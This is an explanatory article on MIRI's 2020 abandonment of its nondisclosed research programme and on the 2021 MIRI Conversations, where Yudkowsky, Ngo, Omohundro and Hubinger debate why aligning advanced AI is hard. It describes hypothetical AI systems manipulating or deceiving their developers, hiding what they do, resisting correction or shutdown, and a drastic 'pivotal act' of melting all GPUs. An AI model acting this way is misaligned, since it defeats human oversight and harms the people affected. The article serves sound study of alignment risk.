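# MIRI's 2020 strategy update and the late-2021 MIRI Conversations

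## The research programme that MIRI gave up in December 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer, co-founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares was its executive director in 2020. In December of that year MIRI announced that its main line of technical work, the research its leaders had been most excited about since 2017, had largely failed. Eleven months later it began to publish chat logs in which Yudkowsky said he saw no working plan for surviving advanced AI, and argued over the reasons with more hopeful researchers. Some years later, MIRI began to call for a halt to AI development.

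Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across domains at least as well as people. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. MIRI has always focused on that last case. People can usually correct a weak system that pursues the wrong goal, but a system that can outthink its makers might prevent them from correcting it.

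### The 2017 research directions

MIRI's first research agenda, published in 2014, was mathematical. Under the heading "agent foundations", its researchers asked questions such as how a system could reason about itself and how it could sensibly assign probabilities to mathematical statements it had not yet proved. In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a second programme, which came out of ideas from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had started a forerunner around 2015. *2018 Update*, by Nate Soares (2018), is the fullest public description of the programme. It describes aims and attitudes more than results, and names three themes.

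The most ambitious part of the programme was to find new low-level foundations for optimisation, the process by which a computer searches for something that scores well on a given measure. Modern machine learning mostly uses gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output. The training program measures the error in the output, calculates which way to move each number to reduce it, moves them all slightly, and repeats the process many times. This can produce a very capable system, but nobody chooses what the individual numbers represent, and it is hard to work that out afterwards. Soares wanted a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent that people could understand from the start. It did not have to be fast, and he conceded that the algorithms MIRI was studying would not be classifying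 pictures of cats anytime soon.

A second theme was to find parts of thinking that a machine could carry out transparently, without going back to the hand-written symbols and rules of early AI. The third was to use running software to experiment with alignment problems "deeper" than any researchers had yet put into a computational environment. Soares did not say which problems he meant.

Soares gave two reasons for looking beyond gradient descent. First, he thought an AGI built on principles similar to those of today's systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made such systems much more robust. Second, he feared that developers would reach AGI the way evolution produced human intelligence, by applying enormous amounts of optimisation to a system without knowing what goals it would develop internally. Natural selection optimised genomes only for spreading genes,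 but it produced brains with goals of their own. Those goals had merely correlated with the spread of genes in the past, so people now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. How far the analogy holds depends on how closely training resembles evolution, which people later debated.

Soares judged the new work by how far it brought "deconfusion", and did not expect it to yield a design for a safe AGI directly. He defined deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples was AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Intuitively, nobody needs to worry about AlphaGo taking over the world, because it reasons only about a Go board. But Soares could not say precisely how that differs from reasoning about the world. Accuracy cannot be the difference, because ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the world despite having badly mistaken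 ideas about it. He thought that part of the alignment problem would lack even a clear name until someone could state the distinction.

Engineers could help with the 2017 research directions, whereas MIRI's older work had needed an unusual sort of mathematician. The new work involved building software to test intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares believed that time spent by good engineers would now produce research progress, and MIRI hired accordingly. At the end of 2017, it had set out to add around ten research staff in two years. In its December fundraising post, MIRI (2019) reported eight additions and expected a ninth in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

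Almost none of the results became public. In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that findings stayed internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. This was partly because writing things up takes time and Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas. The more distinctive worry was that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, in which a computer carries upper and lower bounds through a calculation, makes results more trustworthy without speeding anything up. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to developing the machine learning that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery its own work would produce. Its researchers also reported that they thought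 more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

Soares also listed the drawbacks: harder recruitment, less outside feedback, less help to other researchers and more difficulty in raising money. He expected MIRI to offset some of the damage to recruitment but to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. In hindsight, the loss of feedback looks the most serious, since outside criticism is a common way for a research group to learn early that an idea is flawed, though it is unclear whether it would have helped here.

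### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019, Soares wrote in MIRI's fundraising post that progress had been slower than he expected but "steady", and that he felt less confused each week. For example, he had noticed that order theory, a branch of mathematics about ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have exciting results yet, having spent the time repairing his own frameworks instead, but he still expected them "reasonably soon" and thought the team was on a productive track.

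A year later Soares had changed his mind. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020), a post by MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, quoted him as saying that the attempt to find workable foundations for alignable AI without gradient descent had "largely failed". By this he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts there. MIRI did not report a theorem that ruled the approach out or an experiment that went wrong. Its newsletter described the change more mildly, as "less concrete progress than we expected" and a decision to scale the work back.

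The two reports can be reconciled, because someone can feel less confused each week and still be decades from a usable result. Soares acknowledged in 2019 that he had no concrete results to check that feeling against. This suggests that deconfusion, as a measure of progress, gave MIRI's leaders little warning.

Soares offered three possible causes without choosing between them: MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the domain might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. If the problem was execution, a better team could still pursue the idea, but a flawed theory would be a reason for everyone to drop it. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might yet rescue the projects, for instance by finding mistakes in how the team had carried them out.

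The deciding argument was that alignment research is useful only if it is ready by the time someone builds AGI. If a line of work is sound in principle but will probably be too late, researchers do better to switch to something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. Soares thought the 2017 directions were moving so slowly that they would probably be too late. He and Yudkowsky appear to have turned to those directions partly for a similar reason, because they had come to expect AGI sooner and doubted that agent foundations would be finished in time.

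The argument is valid, but it depends on estimates of how long AGI will take and how long the research would take, and Soares published neither. It is also strongest when there is a better project to switch to, and MIRI had none in December 2020. Soares described MIRI as "regrouping", and Bourgon listed three possibilities, which MIRI could combine. It might host a varied set of approaches, with some exchange of ideas between them. It might explore for a while and then commit to a single new approach, if it found one with a real chance of success. Or it might use insights from the 2017 directions in later plans in some other form.

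Outsiders can check very little of this. They cannot see what MIRI built or how far the new foundations got, so they cannot tell which of Soares's three causes is right, whether he gave up too early, or whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous out of circulation. The earlier agenda, agent foundations, was easier to check because its papers were public. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that was considering a grant to MIRI, commissioned reviews from eight academics as part of its assessment of that agenda. It concluded that progress had been limited and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work it might fund. MIRI could dispute these conclusions, and third parties could read the papers and judge for themselves. Even so, Open Philanthropy recalled in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) that it had found the work's technical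 quality hard to evaluate. For the 2017 directions, the public has only Soares's judgement and no papers to check it against, though he had no obvious interest in exaggerating it.

### What MIRI kept

MIRI scaled back the 2017 directions, but its agent foundations work continued in parallel under other researchers, although people sometimes took the announcement to mean that MIRI was abandoning foundational research altogether. Bourgon's update described two pieces of public work from 2020 as the most interesting, both abstract and neither part of the failed programme.

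Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed border between the agent and its surroundings. A frame is in effect a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and the resulting world in each cell, and the same situation can have many frames. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, addresses a weakness of ordinary probabilistic reasoning, which tends to assume that the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration. In their theory, the reasoner works with sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst case among them, so it can act sensibly even when its hypotheses do not include the real environment.

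The failure of MIRI's alternative to mainstream machine learning did not make its leaders any warmer towards what other groups were doing. Bourgon wrote that they remained "quite pessimistic" about most existing alignment proposals, and that their next directions were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. He did not argue for this pessimism, which Yudkowsky defended at length only in 2021. This was the leadership's view in particular. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, had spent part of 2020 writing an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them designed for ordinary machine learning, and Bourgon's update listed the overview among the year's work.

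Some of the staff working on the 2017 directions left MIRI, some stayed to try to rescue that work, and some moved to other experiments. Bourgon did not say how many were in each group. In the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, salaries and wages, excluding executives' pay, fell from $3.69 million in 2020 to $3.53 million in 2021, which does not suggest a sudden exodus.

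### Whether money was the problem

MIRI was fairly comfortable financially at the start of 2020. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that it had raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million and had enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the secrecy policy or could not evaluate MIRI without more published research, so the policy did hurt fundraising, as Soares had predicted. The review also gave several other explanations, including low cryptocurrency prices, and did not rank them.

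Large funders more than made up the difference. In April 2020 MIRI announced a grant of $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy (*MIRI's largest grant to date!*, 2020). With the rest of an earlier grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. The secrecy does not seem to have deterred Open Philanthropy, although it had not been persuaded by a review of the research. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), a committee set the size of the main $6.2 million portion by pooling its members' judgements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from technology investors, gave $903,000 in 2020, made up of $340,000 announced in MIRI's *May 2020 Newsletter* (2020) and $563,000 later in the year. Other contributors added about $1.1 million.

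Bourgon put spending for 2020 at slightly above $7.4 million. That was more than the $6.8 million he had projected, largely because the pandemic had led MIRI to move staff out of Berkeley. For 2021 he forecast between $6 million and $7.5 million. The filings, in millions of dollars, show how this turned out:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
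| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |

The jump in 2021 came mostly from two cryptocurrency gifts, which MIRI described that May in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this money a year from 2021 to 2024 and had to keep the rest for 2025. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave ether worth $4,378,159. The gifts total just under $20 million, which fits the $25.8 million in contributions that MIRI reported to the tax authorities for 2021. At least $13 million of the year-end total could not be spent until later years, but the rest was enough for more than two years at MIRI's 2021 rate of spending.

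So a shortage of money is a poor explanation for MIRI's decision. MIRI had come close to its hiring target, it gave up the programme in a year when its income exceeded its expenses, and it chose not to hold a fundraiser that winter because it had strong support and no firm plans to put to donors. It received the cryptocurrency five months after the decision and did not reverse course. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dated the scaling back of its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, well before it turned to public warnings and policy.

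Soares himself described a different shortage. In November 2021, MIRI offered $1.2 million for a collection of interactive stories annotated with their authors' thoughts, which it wanted for training language models to produce reasoning that people could read (MIRI, 2021). MIRI had tried the project privately in mid-2021 and found the work too slow. Soares wrote in the announcement that the limiting bottleneck was MIRI's capacity to carry out such projects, and that it was short of people who could lead them without constant help from Yudkowsky. Another bottleneck, he wrote, was that he knew of no plan for a very good future that he thought had much hope, and prizes could not directly address this.

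## Yudkowsky's case that no existing plan would work, published in November 2021

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky invited a group of people into an online chat room to ask him what anyone could still do about AGI. Nine months earlier, MIRI had announced that its 2017 research directions had largely failed. The questioners were anonymous, even to MIRI, and Yudkowsky asked them to say only what they actually thought. MIRI (2021) published a partly redacted log on its blog on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

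One participant began by asking how Yudkowsky would reassign researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. He first answered, "I don't know." He thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and did not see a way out through hard work alone. He said people could only prepare for a "miracle", meaning some development that his picture of the problem had wrongly ruled out. He described this preparation as trying to "die with more dignity", because people who were failing in a more dignified way would be better placed to use a miracle if one came. Asked what this involved, he suggested persuading AGI groups to publish less and to coordinate instead of racing. He added that none of this would save anyone without technical progress on alignment.

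### From the first AGI to a pivotal act

Yudkowsky started from the best case, in which only a few groups have AGI for three months to two years. He imagined that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would build AGI first and that someone else would follow about a year later. If the second group was Anthropic, a company recently founded by former OpenAI staff, it might also hold back. But within about two years the technology would reach Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another.

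Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to be a system that becomes more capable when its operators give it more computing power. For a long time, he thought, nobody would have aligned it well enough to increase its computing power very far without killing everyone. Many developers would do so anyway, because they found it exciting or profitable and did not expect a catastrophe. In one of his examples, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal a copy. China and Russia decide not to run theirs, but everyone still dies because France gives its copy to three French companies.

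The first group therefore cannot save the world just by being careful with its own system. It needs what Yudkowsky called a pivotal act, a use of the first AGI that stops anyone else from building one that destroys the world. He described this on 5 September, at the start of his debate with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher. His example was to build self-replicating nanosystems, machines on the scale of molecules, and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He was not proposing to do this, because nanosystems operating in the open world would need a great deal of alignment work and he had an easier act in mind that he did not name. He used melting GPUs as a stand-in because it seemed about as powerful and about as far outside acceptable politics. He also assumed that people could not carry out the act unaided, since otherwise they could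 do it now.

The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that nobody knows how to align an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, and that two years would be too little time to find out. When a participant asked whether the main difficulty was technical or social, he said technical. Another said that humanity's inability to agree not to build AGI sounded like a coordination problem. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but that "Earth was never going to go down that route". So he called the problem technical partly because of a political forecast, which he defended much less than his technical claims.

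Several other steps in the argument are also forecasts. The case for a pivotal act is weaker if the leading groups keep their lead for a decade, or if partly aligned systems can gradually make later ones safer without a single decisive act. But the argument does not depend on an AI suddenly rewriting itself into a superintelligence. When Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, he thought very fast progress required self-improvement. By 2021 he had seen fairly simple systems improve quickly with more computing power alone, and he thought AGI might stay below superintelligence for a while, though he was not sure this would help.

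### Why safety training might not carry over

Yudkowsky used an arithmetic analogy to explain why alignment is hard. He predicted that if developers taught an early AGI that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special situations, then made it much more capable without retraining it, it would eventually work out that the answer is 4. The general methods it uses for the rest of arithmetic also give 4, and as those methods get stronger, they are likely to generalise better than an exception taught for a few situations.

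He expected the same thing to happen with manipulation. Developers would start with a system too weak to fool them and use gradient descent to train out any behaviour they could recognise as manipulative. When they scaled the system up, it would become much better at modelling people and at searching for actions that bring about a given result. Because influencing people and hiding that influence are useful for many different goals, the search would find kinds of manipulation that nobody had labelled during training and that people could not detect.

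Yudkowsky argued that once a system was dangerously capable, developers could not simply train it again, because it might deceive them into labelling a bad output as good, or kill them before they labelled anything. For the same reason, they could not do the original training at that level of capability. They would have to train the system in safe conditions and rely on that training to keep it safe in dangerous ones, where it would think differently and meet different situations. He thought corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, would be especially unlikely to survive the change, because it is hard to describe a coherent planner that accepts being switched off but has no incentive to manipulate people into switching it off.

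One participant argued that a system that seemed to follow human values would not suddenly stop doing so at some level of power, because its faults would show up earlier in simpler forms. The participant added that an AI would need "deep patches", not surface ones, to be useful on complex problems at all. Yudkowsky answered that a very smart system would also see the value of hiding what it was doing. This is a good answer for systems that can already hide things well, but it does not show that developers would miss the clumsy attempts of weaker ones.

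The analogy is also imperfect. A better reasoner has grounds to drop the belief that 2 + 2 = 5, because it is false and conflicts with everything else the system knows about arithmetic. Greater intelligence does not by itself give a system a reason to abandon an aversion to manipulating people, because the aversion is not a false belief. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on training producing something shallower than a real aversion, such as a habit of avoiding the recognisable cases. He thought developers could in principle do better, and told Ngo that someone with a textbook from 100 years in the future could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He worried that nobody would work out the methods in time.

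### Technical plans and their defenders

A participant suggested using AI only on well-specified problems, with a limited set of possible actions, and having people approve each action only once they understood why it was good. Yudkowsky accepted that people could do many things with AIs too weak to fool them, such as generating pictures of cats, but said none of these was "powerful enough to save the world". An AI that designed nanosystems might be, but people could not reliably check what its DNA sequences would do. The participant had already conceded that the plan would not scale to superintelligence and wanted it only to buy time to study early AGIs. Yudkowsky was asking for a plan that would end the danger, which a plan meant to help people find a better one will usually not do.

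The next suggestion was "scalable oversight", in which AI tools help people check work they could not check alone. Yudkowsky had seen no plausible account of how thoughts that people can inspect would add up to a trustworthy design that they cannot inspect. He thought people could not rely on checking the arguments for the design instead, because an untrustworthy superintelligence could argue them into believing false things, so they would need some reason to trust it before they read its arguments.

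His questioner replied that, under the plan, people would work out how to build nanosystems "the hard way", without starting from a superintelligence, and use AI to speed up only the steps they already knew how to check. Yudkowsky objected that training a fast system to imitate a slow, careful process would introduce errors, because gradient descent is imperfect. He also thought the careful route would take far too long, and expected China to end the world with code stolen from DeepMind 50 years before anyone finished. Soares had made this second objection to MIRI's own programme in 2020, and in both cases it depends heavily on how soon AGI comes.

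Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and the only questioner to give his name, wanted to constrain AI with mathematical proofs. He pointed out that computers can check proofs with little computation. A 500-line program could quickly check all of the about 38,000 theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, and GPT-f, an early AI theorem prover, could already prove 56% of them. Omohundro proposed that developers define limits on an AI's behaviour, prove that the software respects them, and eventually run powerful AI only on hardware that verifies the proof first. Developers would start with very conservative limits and relax them as they learned more.

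Yudkowsky asked what kind of theorem this would be. He did not see how a theorem about the unreadable numbers inside a neural network could imply that the system was not trying to harm people. Omohundro cited interval arithmetic, which Soares had used as an example of safe research. It limits numerical error but takes about twice the usual computation. Yudkowsky replied that numerical error was never going to be what killed anyone.

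Omohundro had a better answer for physical behaviour. To prove that a robot butler will not leave the house, engineers need a formal description of the robot, its software and the building, and he thought they could write one. He also expected the field to abandon today's "sloppy" neural networks fairly soon, but admitted that he did not yet know how to constrain an AI's use of language. Yudkowsky thought that even a more readable kind of AI would leave a gap between what people could prove and what they wanted to be true. That gap is narrower for tasks like the butler's, but Omohundro did not show how to close it for an AI that talks to people or plans in the open world.

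Evan Hubinger, who was part of MIRI's circle, raised another objection five days after the chat appeared. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), he accepted for the sake of argument that a pivotal act might mean designing a nanosystem, but thought that a "myopic" AI, whose goal concerns only its own next action, might do it without deceiving anyone. For example, such an AI might try to give the answer closest to what an idealised group of people would give after long consultation. It could reason about the distant future to work out that answer, but its goal would not depend on which future came about, so it would have no motive to deceive.

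Yudkowsky compared this to the mice's plan to bell the cat. He replied in the comments that designing a nanosystem is far-sighted work, whatever the AI's internal parts look like. Hubinger said this missed his point, since he was not denying that the AI would think ahead. Hubinger conceded that imitating the idealised group was probably too weak for a pivotal act, and that a faithful imitation of a deceptive process would also be deceptive. Developers would have to choose something more powerful to imitate that was still honest. He thought such targets existed, but the two did not settle the matter in that exchange.

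### Why Yudkowsky rejected political delay

When a participant asked whether stirring up public fear could make every AGI project harder, Yudkowsky asked what the delay would be for. He said it might last three months or two years and would use up a lot of goodwill, and everyone would still die at the end. He added that fear might also turn people against the one project that could make use of a miracle, or persuade governments to build their own AGI first. A second participant noted that public hostility had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months, and a third doubted that fear was nearly certain to block a useful project. Yudkowsky said he did not want to dismiss the whole strategy, but he thought the genetics case supported him because the public had rejected good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries.

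His objection was strongest against delay without a purpose. Extra years would be valuable if they could produce the missing technical ideas, even if nobody could say in advance what those ideas were. He gave this possibility little weight because he thought current research was not making progress and expected any public campaign to get out of control. MIRI later took a different view of political delay when it called for a halt to AI development.

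Ngo raised two political options on 8 September, in the second session of his debate with Yudkowsky. AI might help monitor all potential AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger convincing enough to make world leaders restrict progress.

Yudkowsky thought that countries would not accept adequate monitoring, given their past behavior, and that the level they might accept would fail once the know-how spread. He also questioned what the AI was contributing, since people could try monitoring without it (though he asked them not to, because he expected it to backfire). He equated arguments compelling enough to persuade leaders with "superhuman manipulation", which he considered about the worst domain in which to align an AI. This seems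 too quick, since a demonstration can convince people by showing them something true. Ngo did not press the point because he felt less expert on geopolitics and found it more sensitive to discuss in public, so the political half of Yudkowsky's case got much less scrutiny than the technical half.

### His verdict on the field, and what he still wanted

Yudkowsky thought that almost everyone in alignment research was avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects they knew would lead to a publishable paper. Apart from the work of a few people, he saw "a vast desert" of research that seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". He thought more money would not obviously help, because it produced more low-quality work.

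Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was one of the exceptions. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's foundational ideas were "all wrong", but that he was one of the few people trying to have any, and that with ten more like him "something might go right". He thought Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late". Yudkowsky expected that when researchers needed to know whether the AGI was plotting to kill them, they would be looking at interesting patterns in one layer of a network. He also praised Stuart Armstrong's work on the shutdown problem and an idea from Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, for AIs that do not push their goals to the extreme.

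A participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that the two of them probably agreed about the value of small steps over decades, but disagreed about how many decades were left and how hard alignment was. This is a fair account of the dispute, and it means his verdict on the field depends more than it seems to on those two estimates. Someone who expected AGI much later could reasonably see the same papers as progress in a young science.

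He still wanted secrecy most of all. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. Keeping a result internal uses the least. Announcing the result, explaining how to get it, releasing the code and releasing the trained model each use more, and each brings the researcher more prestige. He wanted DeepMind in particular to let people keep discoveries within small groups and still earn promotions and high salaries. He thought that if 150 employees knew an idea, some would eventually talk about it over a beer. He also thought laboratories had to start keeping secrets early, because by the time AGI was obviously close, almost everything needed to build it would already be public.

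This extends the policy MIRI adopted for itself in 2018 to the large laboratories, and it could bring them the same loss of outside criticism. Yudkowsky also wanted somewhere to test "a few stupid ideas" he had about machine learning. He would have liked to work with a handful of trusted people, perhaps five at Anthropic, on a project closed off from the rest of the company.

### How certain he was, and whether the pessimism was new

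Yudkowsky gave no probability of doom in the chat. The figure of about 85% at the start of the log is Soares's estimate of the chance that AGI will arrive by 2070.

Yudkowsky's comments on Ngo's summary of their debate are the best evidence of how he meant his forecast. Ngo's draft described him as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". On 8 September Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to "declaring for lying down and dying", and wrote instead that the techniques were not on course to be good enough, "missing by not a little". Ngo revised the sentence but kept "will", and on 9 September Yudkowsky objected again, writing that on current or similar courses of action humanity was "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving, unless a miracle occurs". The next day he accepted Ngo's offer to add "on our current trajectory".

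Yudkowsky's forecast was conditional on the course not changing, but under that condition he held it very firmly. The condition gives little comfort unless a change is likely, and he had just found fault with most of the changes people suggested to him.

Readers still had trouble working out exactly what Yudkowsky was claiming. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rewrote the chat as a list of 42 claims and found that he agreed with 37. Most of his doubts were about whether AGI would come as soon as Soares thought and from something like current methods. He already shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook, so this was not quite an independent check. Before publishing, he showed the list to Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, and most of Bensinger's corrections made it less gloomy. In one, Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky thought a project careful enough to keep its chance of success above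 25% would take 50% longer than a reckless one or two years longer, whichever was less. If so, even a short lead might be enough after a technical breakthrough, which helps to explain why Yudkowsky cared so much about secrecy.

In December Bensinger complained that readers were turning "very dire" into "hopeless", and "we are not on track" into "let's give up". His post, *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), broadly endorsed Yudkowsky's picture but argued against despair. Its reasons included that ten thousand failed attempts do not prove that a technical problem has no solution, and that very few people had worked on this one. A commenter replied that "hopeless" was a fair reading, because even when trying to encourage people in his preface, Yudkowsky had written "Maybe the horse will sing", and horses cannot sing. The two readings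 imply similar odds but differ on whether the work is worth continuing, and on that question Bensinger's is closer to what Yudkowsky wrote to Ngo.

Most of Bensinger's reasons came from a 2018 list. He had written it for friends, partly because he thought many people in the community around MIRI were already too pessimistic about AGI. The list also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that Christiano's approach could not produce an aligned, powerful AGI without starting from an aligned superintelligence. In the comments, Bensinger wrote that MIRI had never thought its search for an alternative to deep learning was likely to succeed, only that it was worth trying.

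Bensinger said that he would now remove a line about Soares and Yudkowsky feeling "pretty good about MIRI's current research", and that he was himself "a bit more pessimistic" than in 2018. He was speaking only for himself and warned that the list was one-sided, so it is indirect evidence of Yudkowsky's views. But it suggests that Yudkowsky had held a low opinion of other people's plans for several years by 2021, and that he had lost much of his confidence in MIRI's own since 2018.

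## The debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard

The MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs from late 2021, which MIRI published between November 2021 and March 2022. They open with a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time. The debate began on 5 September 2021, and Soares moderated it. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Carl Shulman and several other researchers joined the series later.

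Ngo accepted that people would find it very hard to align arbitrarily capable AI. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the alignment work. Much of the debate was about whether an AI could be good enough at research to help and still be safe to use.

### Science without a drive for power

In the first dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that AI could become superhuman at mathematics, science and even alignment research before it was good at seeking power, because training would reward those skills and not power-seeking. He cited as evidence GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but hardly pursued goals and became incoherent when it ran for long. He said he would have been much less optimistic if developers had needed to train language models to act in complex environments before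 they could reason.

Ngo thought humans have both intelligence and ambition because of how they evolved. Their ancestors had to survive in a harsh physical world and compete in groups where seeking power paid off. Children also do not inherit their parents' knowledge, so each generation has to learn about the world afresh, which favours flexible learners. A network trained on mathematics problems faces none of these pressures. Evolution has done very little to adapt brains to science, so Ngo expected an Einstein-level AI scientist to be much easier to build than an AI equally skilled at taking over the world.

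Yudkowsky agreed with most of these points about evolution but did not think they removed the danger. He replied that hard problems call for general search, and that skill at it carries over from one domain to another. For example, natural selection favored people who were good at chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants. He called this kind of search consequentialism, by which he meant looking for actions or plans that bring about a given outcome, not the ethical theory.

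He compared this to driving. An AI trained to drive red cars very well could drive blue cars with a few alterations, because the two skills are almost the same. Its developers might teach it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they cannot expect it to lack the ability just because it never practised on them.

The analogy illustrates the claim but gives it little support, because everyone already knows that a car's colour makes no difference to driving it, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much designing an experiment has in common with taking over the world. Yudkowsky said he had rarely managed to explain what such tasks share. He argued instead that people who do not know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. Ngo answered that people who do not know how abilities work also tend to assume that separate ones go together. Yudkowsky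 agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that anything that sees can also hear.

### Shallow and deep patterns

GPT-3 supports Ngo's case only if more capable systems resemble it. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 worked by combining "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", which he contrasted with deep patterns, general problem-solving methods that carry over to new domains. He suspected that developers would not reach AGI just by adding more layers to systems like GPT-3.

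Ngo doubted that there was a sharp line between memorising patterns and general intelligence. In a written statement dated 25 September, he described a continuous spectrum from one to the other. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others, and if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. Chess, Go and protein folding had all been mastered by systems far less general than people had expected. Ngo thought the same would happen with theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so he could not claim to have predicted their success.

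The best evidence for a sharp line is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two species separated fairly recently, so Ngo thought it unlikely that humans had acquired a major new way of thinking. He attributed the gap to more gradual changes: humans have bigger brains, some small adaptations that help them learn from one another, and a rich culture to learn from. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so he did not expect access to it to cause a sudden leap.

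Ngo also claimed that an AI trained only to answer questions would have about as much difficulty acting in the world as chimpanzees have learning science. Beth Barnes, another researcher, doubted this because she thought predicting the world and influencing it might be much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science.

Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more patterns requires abstraction, but he did not think systems like GPT-3 could keep developing deeper abstractions until they matched people. He said he had reasons but would not list the abilities such systems lacked in public, because that might help someone build AGI. His refusal fits his views on secrecy, but it meant Ngo could not examine a claim on which much of their disagreement depended.

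### The theorem-prover

Yudkowsky conceded most on mathematics. He thought developers could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover with no real-world goals. A network full of memorised patterns would suggest promising steps, and a separate program would direct the search, like the one that looks ahead in DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero. In a comment on Ngo's written case, he said he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended.

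He did not think such a system would save anyone, because he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop other people from building a dangerous AGI. He said that if there were one, he would switch to that research immediately.

He thought science would be much harder to make safe. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and look for experiments whose outcomes would distinguish between them, which already means planning for consequences.

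Ngo thought a system could have a little of this ability without having a lot. For example, an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might analyse data very well but forget what it was doing after a week, because its training had never rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky said that limiting memory was one of several sensible precautions, though it could fail. He wrote, "If you can save the world using a rock ..." and asked what anyone would do with an AI weakened this way.

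### A planner that only answers hypothetical questions

On 8 September Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex recognises objects without trying to achieve anything, and asked why a planning system could not produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path to an outcome, so any system that reliably finds good plans must be selecting them for their outcomes.

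Ngo then made the proposal more precise. Suppose developers build a system that receives a situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. When they give it a hypothetical situation, the system must reason about consequences to write the plan, but it is not trying to change anything. Ngo later summed this up as doing consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

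Yudkowsky accepted that such a system could exist and would be somewhat safer, but he doubted that gradient descent would produce it, because a system trained on hypothetical problems might still come to care about real ones. He also thought a plan that would kill the system's operators in a hypothetical situation might kill them in the real one. Finally, he argued that anyone who wanted to save the world with the planner would have to give it the real world as its "hypothetical" situation. It would then be planning how to steer real events, and someone could make it act on its plans by adding one line of code.

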